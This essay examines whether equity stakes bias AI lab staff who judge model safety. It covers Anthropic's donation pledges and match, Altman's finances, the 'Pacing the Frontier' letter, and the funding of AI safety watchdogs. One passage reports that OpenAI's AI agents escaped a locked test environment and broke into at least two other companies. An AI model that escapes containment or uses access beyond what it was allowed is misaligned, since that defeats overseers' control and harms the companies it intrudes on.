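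Colleagues should take the shareholder's warning more seriously, because she is reluctant to give one. But she misses twice as many dangerous models, so her approval is weaker evidence that a model is safe. Companies release most of the models they test, so people usually have to rely on that approval. The objection is strongest if the main danger is that management ignores good warnings, and weakest if it is that nobody gives them.

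### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The number of signatories soon passed 1,200 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder. The Anthropic co-founders' stakes averaged about $20 billion at the listing.

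Kaplan signed the letter, so owning equity does not make it impossible to admit that AI might need to slow down. But signing required very little sacrifice from shareholders. The signatories requested tools that governments and companies might use later, and any slowdown would apply to every leading lab. A shareholder who would lose heavily if Anthropic alone paused might lose little if its competitors paused too, and could even gain if the rules kept new rivals out. According to the letter, competition discourages each company from slowing down unilaterally.

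Signing the letter also did not mean defying an employer, since OpenAI publicly supported its aim in a statement that thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Supporting some way to slow down was hardly a radical position by then. A week before the letter was published, OpenAI had revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, as Axios described in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

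We can't learn much about bias from the letter without knowing whether staff with large equity stakes were less likely to sign than similar colleagues with small ones. Even that comparison would only show their views on a collective slowdown. The harder test is whether a shareholder will recommend that her own company delay a model while its rivals continue.

### Sam Altman without shares

Sam Altman ran OpenAI for years without the equity that worries Scholl. In May 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that he had no equity in OpenAI and that it paid him enough for health insurance. He did have a small indirect interest through an early investment in OpenAI by a fund of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run.

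Altman's other investments were much larger. The Wall Street Journal estimated in June 2024 that they were worth at least $2.8 billion, and some of the companies did business with OpenAI or hoped to. He was a major shareholder in Reddit when it agreed to supply OpenAI with data, though OpenAI said its independent directors had approved the deal. He had also invested $375 million in Helion, a fusion company that could sell power to AI data centres. So Altman could gain from OpenAI's growth without owning any OpenAI stock, and a rule that covered only that stock would have missed most of his financial interest.

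In September 2024, news reports said that OpenAI was discussing giving Sam Altman a 7 percent stake, worth more than $10 billion at the valuation then under negotiation. Altman denied that he was about to receive a giant stake, and OpenAI's chairman said the board had discussed equity for him but had not settled on a figure. He received no equity in the October 2025 restructuring. When OpenAI publishes its application to go public, it will have to state how many shares he owns and describe significant dealings between OpenAI and companies in which he has a material interest.

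Equity may matter even though Altman pushed OpenAI to grow about as fast as any owner would have. He had power, fame and a place in history to gain from its success, and his reinstatement in 2023 showed how much he valued the job. He is also one unusual person, and nobody knows how he would have behaved with a 7 percent stake. When the escaped agents alarmed him in July 2026, he paused training and said that the world might have to pace AI development. Perhaps he would have found that harder with $10 billion of his own at risk.

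A safety researcher without shares would have similar but weaker motives. She might want a promotion, access to the most advanced models, or a good reference for her next job. Removing her equity would help most if her employer also protected her from losing these things when she gives unwelcome advice.

### Cash pay and the rule for US officials

Carlsmith distinguished several policies that people tend to conflate. A company could pay all its staff in cash. It could pay only safety staff in cash, in an amount comparable to other employees' total pay. Or it could change nothing, and leave safety staff under informal pressure to refuse their equity and accept a large pay cut.

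Paying everyone in cash instead of equity would remove the most bias, including the pressure from colleagues who own stock, but it would be expensive. A commenter on *Pay risk evaluators in cash, not equity* estimated in 2024 that mid-level technical staff at the large labs earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in equity. At that rate, replacing the equity of 1,000 employees would cost about $600 million a year. Replacing it for only 50 risk evaluators would cost about $30 million a year, which a company the size of Anthropic can easily afford.

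The company would have to decide who counts as an evaluator, and staff might hesitate to move into those jobs. "Comparable" pay is also hard to define. An employee who took $600,000 in cash instead of shares when Anthropic was worth $60 billion would have missed a gain of several million dollars. The company can match a share grant's initial value in cash, but if it also promised to match later gains, the evaluator would again have a reason to want a high share price. Without that promise, cash pay will attract fewer people when they expect the share price to rise sharply.

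A large part of the problem with employees voluntarily refusing equity is that it costs the company nothing. The most conscientious employees would give up the most money, while those most swayed by equity would keep theirs. Carlsmith worried that paying safety staff less would push strong researchers who care about both safety and money to work on making models more capable instead.

The US government restricts this choice for its own officials. A criminal statute forbids executive branch officials, other than the president and vice president, to work on a specific matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of a spouse or minor child. Officials with such a stake normally have to sell it or take no part in the matter. The rules exempt small holdings, up to $15,000 of publicly traded stock in a company directly involved. Officials who must sell can obtain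 a certificate that postpones capital gains tax if they move the money into government bonds or diversified funds.

The evaluator's $8.3 million in Anthropic shares is about 550 times the exempt amount. If she tested the same Anthropic model for a federal agency, she would almost certainly have to sell her shares or give the work to someone else. Recusal makes little sense at Anthropic because nearly everything she evaluates affects the share price. Her lockup also prevents her from selling most of her stock before spring. To hold her to the officials' standard now, Anthropic would have to buy back her vested shares, replace her unvested grant with cash, and make an exception to the lockup.

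## Giving the equity away: Anthropic's staff, founders and early investors

Anthropic's donation match lets an employee send much more to charity than she gives up. For staff who joined by 2024, Anthropic adds three shares for every share they pledge, on up to half of their equity grant. For later hires, it adds one share for each share pledged, on up to a quarter of the grant. Early staff kept their terms when Anthropic cut the match. Canelakes took the two rates from plan documents that Anthropic filed with its listing, and reported that about half of staff take part.

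These pledges can be legally binding. Drake Thomas, the employee who defended keeping his equity, made a binding pledge of half of it, the most his match covers. He later wondered whether this was a mistake, because the pledged money has to go to charities that US law bars from supporting political candidates, and he thought political donations might do enough good to outweigh the match and the tax savings. A binding pledge therefore makes it hard for an employee to decide later to keep the money, but it also limits where she can give it if her views change.

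Anthropic pays the match in Class N shares, as Pollard reported. These carry almost no voting rights, though according to Anthropic they generally convert to ordinary Class A stock when the holder sells to an unrelated buyer. Each new share slightly dilutes other shareholders' stakes in the company. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, described a large non-cash expense that Anthropic disclosed to prospective investors. Two charitable shareholders have irrevocably given their votes to Anthropic's chief executive, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. They gain if the share price rises, but they can't use their votes to press the company on safety.

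According to Canelakes, TechCrunch used a share price of $95 to value the employees' pledges at about $23 billion and the shares Anthropic would add as a match at roughly $53 billion. If those figures are right, staff with the 3-to-1 match pledged about $15 billion and staff with the 1-to-1 match pledged about $8 billion. The pledges and match total $76 billion at that price, and would be worth about $66 billion at the listing price of $83.

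Very little of this had reached charities by late November 2026. In the tender offer early that year, a cap on sales reportedly limited the employees' donor-advised funds to selling a total of about $250 million of stock. Nearly all the rest was promised but not yet in the funds, and most of it can't move before spring because of the lockup.

### How a pledge changes the incentive

Take an early employee with $10 million in shares who pledges half. Anthropic adds $15 million, so charity is due $20 million and she keeps $5 million. Now suppose she has to decide whether to recommend a safety pause that would cut the share price by 30 percent. Before her pledge, the pause would have cost her $3 million. It now costs her $1.5 million, but it also costs charity $6 million. A later hire with the same holding can pledge only a quarter with a match, and her figures look quite different:

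| | Early employee | Later hire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shares pledged | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| Anthropic's match | $15 million | $2.5 million |
| Total due to charity | $20 million | $5 million |
| Shares kept | $5 million | $7.5 million |
| Her own loss if the price falls 30% | $1.5 million | $2.25 million |
| Charity's loss if the price falls 30% | $6 million | $1.5 million |

Donating removes at most half of the bias for an employee who cares only about her own wealth, and may increase it for one who cares about charity. If the early employee values a dollar for her charities as much as a dollar of her own, the pause now costs her the equivalent of $7.5 million, compared with $3 million if she had kept everything. The pledge gives her more reason to protect the share price if she values a charitable dollar at more than 25 cents of her own money. For the later hire, the threshold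 is 50 cents. People who sign up for a donation programme probably care about charity more than most, so I expect many early employees to be above their threshold.

This altruistic incentive differs from the selfish one because the charities' loss is a real loss to the world. At $5,000 per life saved, roughly the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate for its top charities, $6 million would save about 1,200 lives. An honest altruist should count those lives against the pause, but she should also count the risk of human extinction. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, so even a tiny reduction in that risk would justify the pause.

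Nobody can reliably tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk, and her charities give her a reason to settle on the lower number. A generous motive may also be harder to notice than a greedy one. She might feel uneasy about approving a model to protect her house, but not to protect a malaria programme.

### When the exposure ends

The charities are exposed to the share price until the donor-advised fund sells the stock. If the early employee's fund sells all $20 million of stock and buys government bonds before the question of a pause comes up, a 30 percent fall in the share price costs her charities nothing, and she loses only $1.5 million on the shares she kept. If she sells those too, her remaining stake is any equity that has not yet vested.

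An evaluator who donates to free her judgment from financial interest should therefore ask the fund to sell as soon as the rules allow. She may not want to, because many of Anthropic's staff expect the company to keep growing, and a donor who thinks the shares will double can tell herself that selling now would halve what she gives. Anthropic could spare its evaluators this choice by arranging for their funds to sell on a fixed schedule.

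OpenAI's staff have had fewer opportunities to donate shares, because the company was late to allow it and has done so only in limited rounds. An OpenAI evaluator who wants to give away her stake has to wait for a donation round, much as she has to wait for a tender offer to sell.

### The argument from colleagues' shares

Thomas replied to the worry about donated shares by pointing out that his colleagues have pledged far more than he has and want to fund much the same causes. If Anthropic does well, those causes will get that money whether or not he owns any stock. He estimated that if he gave up his own equity, he would still have 99 percent as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed.

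The arithmetic supports him. A 30 percent fall would cut the $76 billion that staff and the company are due to give by about $23 billion. If only 1 percent of the lost money would have gone to causes the early employee cares about, those causes would lose about $230 million. Her own pledge would account for $6 million of that loss, or under 3 percent.

The pool is larger still if she counts Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, to which the company has contributed about 847 million shares. Canelakes reported that the board may add another 2 percent of the company each time its value rises 50 percent above a baseline. This would give anyone who likes the fund's plans another reason to hope the company's value rises.

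But the argument covers only the shares the early employee would donate, and she still has $5 million of her own at stake. It also treats her as equally moved by money she controls and money that strangers control, though most people are not. She chooses where her $20 million goes, perhaps to an organisation that her friends run, and she may find it much easier to picture that organisation closing than a 30 percent cut to a pool of $76 billion.

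If Thomas is right, this is also a problem for Anthropic, because an evaluator who refused all her equity would still have an altruistic reason to protect the share price. So would a trustee with no financial stake who cares about the causes the pledged shares would fund. Only the people holding those shares could reduce the problem, by selling them.

### The founders' 80 percent

Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their equity. That share was worth $112 billion at the listing price, more than the staff pledges and matches combined. Unlike Thomas's pledge, the promise is not legally binding. Anthropic describes the founders' pledges in its S-1 as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided the amounts, dates or recipients.

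The chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the promise in a January 2026 essay as a response to extreme concentration of wealth, not as a remedy for biased judgment. The promise would do little to reduce that bias. A founder with $20 billion in shares would lose $6 billion if their value fell 30 percent, and all of that loss would legally be his until he gave the shares away. Even after keeping the promise in full, he would have $4 billion in stock and would lose $1.2 billion in the same fall.

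The founders can also give away most of their equity without losing control. Through a special share, they collectively hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. A founder keeps a say in how to cast those votes as long as they retain 2 percent of the Class A shares they held at the listing, so they could give away 98 percent, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust still elects most of the board. For anyone worried about bias, this is a fairly good arrangement, because a founder who chose to could give up nearly all of their financial interest without handing the company to investors who care less about safety.

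The founders have a respectable reason to wait before giving. In early 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued their combined pledge at $37.8 billion, based on a Forbes estimate of their stakes and the company's valuation at the time. By the listing, the pledge was worth about three times as much. If the founders had already donated the shares and the charities had sold them immediately, the charities would have missed that gain. But the founders could use the same reasoning to delay again next year, and David Callahan, who edits Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give little at first.

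### Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy and Tallinn

Some of Anthropic's first investors were also major funders of AI safety research. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, transferred their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025. According to Pollard, their spokesperson told The New York Times that they did so to avoid profiting personally. The couple have not disclosed which nonprofit received the stake. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) valued the stake at $500 million and said the plan was to reinvest the returns.

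The couple have gone further than Anthropic's founders because they have transferred their shares to the nonprofit. But they are in roughly the same position as a donor whose fund has not sold, because if the nonprofit still holds the stock, it has more to spend when Anthropic does well. Neither of them decides whether to release a model, but they provide most of the money for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which funds many of the organisations that study and criticise AI companies.

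Open Philanthropy's other ties to the labs did not depend on shares, so a rule about equity would not affect them. In 2017 it recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI's nonprofit, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from that year until 2021 (Fortune, 2025). When it announced the grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who then worked at OpenAI. The siblings later co-founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky joined its staff in January 2025. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, there is no evidence that his job has influenced Coefficient Giving's grants, but there is also no mechanism to prevent such influence.

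Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million. He has said he invested in AI companies partly to influence them on safety from the inside, and by 2023 he doubted this had worked. Investors with that aim have a reason to keep their shares that evaluators lack, because evaluators already have influence through their jobs.

Tallinn is also the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on their safety practices. SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first, but it has lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7. These cuts suggest that Tallinn's money doesn't buy a good rating. The ranking is harder to interpret, because Anthropic may be the most careful of the companies, but a rival could fairly object that one of Anthropic's early investors pays for the comparison and that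 an Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on its method.

### Who will take the money

Anthropic's staff could soon become some of the largest donors to the organisations that check Anthropic's work. The company's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led the policy's drafting, has acknowledged that many employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become a major source of donations for potential reviewers. A reviewer who owns no Anthropic stock but gets half her budget from people who do is not meaningfully independent of the company.

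Critics expect donors to favour groups whose work suits the company. Transformer quoted a commenter on a forum for effective altruists who predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". On this view, nonprofits that run safety tests or do alignment research will prosper, while groups that want AI development halted, such as PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), will get little. This could happen without anyone at Anthropic planning it, if thousands of employees with similar friends, information and financial interests made similar choices.

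Even if the critics are right about where the money goes, equity may not be the reason. Someone who thinks AI development should stop is unlikely to work at Anthropic, so its staff would probably give little to PauseAI even if the company paid them entirely in cash. A better test would compare their donations with those of AI safety researchers who hold similar views but own no lab stock. If the shareholders give noticeably less to groups that favour binding limits on the labs, that would be evidence of a financial bias.

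Anthropic employees' political donations so far somewhat weaken the critics' case. By March 2026, according to Transformer's tracker, employees had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians whom advocates of AI safety regulation regard as champions, including Scott Wiener and Alex Bores. But AI safety laws would bind Anthropic's competitors too, and $401,250 is very little compared with $76 billion.

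Organisations can protect themselves by refusing some of the money. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it accepts nothing from AI companies, their executives, or "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". It added that in practice it has been stricter and has turned down donations to stay impartial. Taken literally, the rule would still let METR accept $1 million from an Anthropic engineer it has never worked with, so its impartiality depends heavily on the stricter practice.

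Other groups have looser rules or none. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from large labs. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from lab employees when Transformer checked in March.

METR's caution means it must raise its budget elsewhere, while less careful groups can expand. METR is still not fully independent, because it can test unreleased models only if the companies let it, and no law requires them to. An evaluator that depends on Anthropic for access has a reason to avoid angering the company, even if it takes no money from the staff.

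Small nonprofits can also suffer when a large donor leaves. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Redwood's tax filing gives no reason for the drop, which may only reflect the timing of grants. Still, a director who has been through such a year will think carefully before offending donors who could prevent another.

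None of this applies to a charity that hands out bed nets. It takes no position on Anthropic's models that a donor could influence, and its nets protect children from malaria just as well when the money comes from AI stock. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose writings inspired much of effective altruism, told Pollard that the coming donations were "a once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to make an impact on extreme poverty. At $5,000 per life, the early employee's $20 million would save about 4,000 people, though the cost per life would probably rise if billions of dollars arrived at once. If she had refused her grant on principle, she could not have donated it, and Anthropic would not have matched the donation.

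Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and sharp critic of effective altruism, would prefer that Anthropic's staff spend their money improving their own industry, because they understand it better than global poverty. His point about expertise is fair, but donations in their own field also create the worst conflicts of interest. A safety evaluator who wants to avoid those conflicts can give to global health and leave funding Anthropic's critics to people who don't own Anthropic stock.
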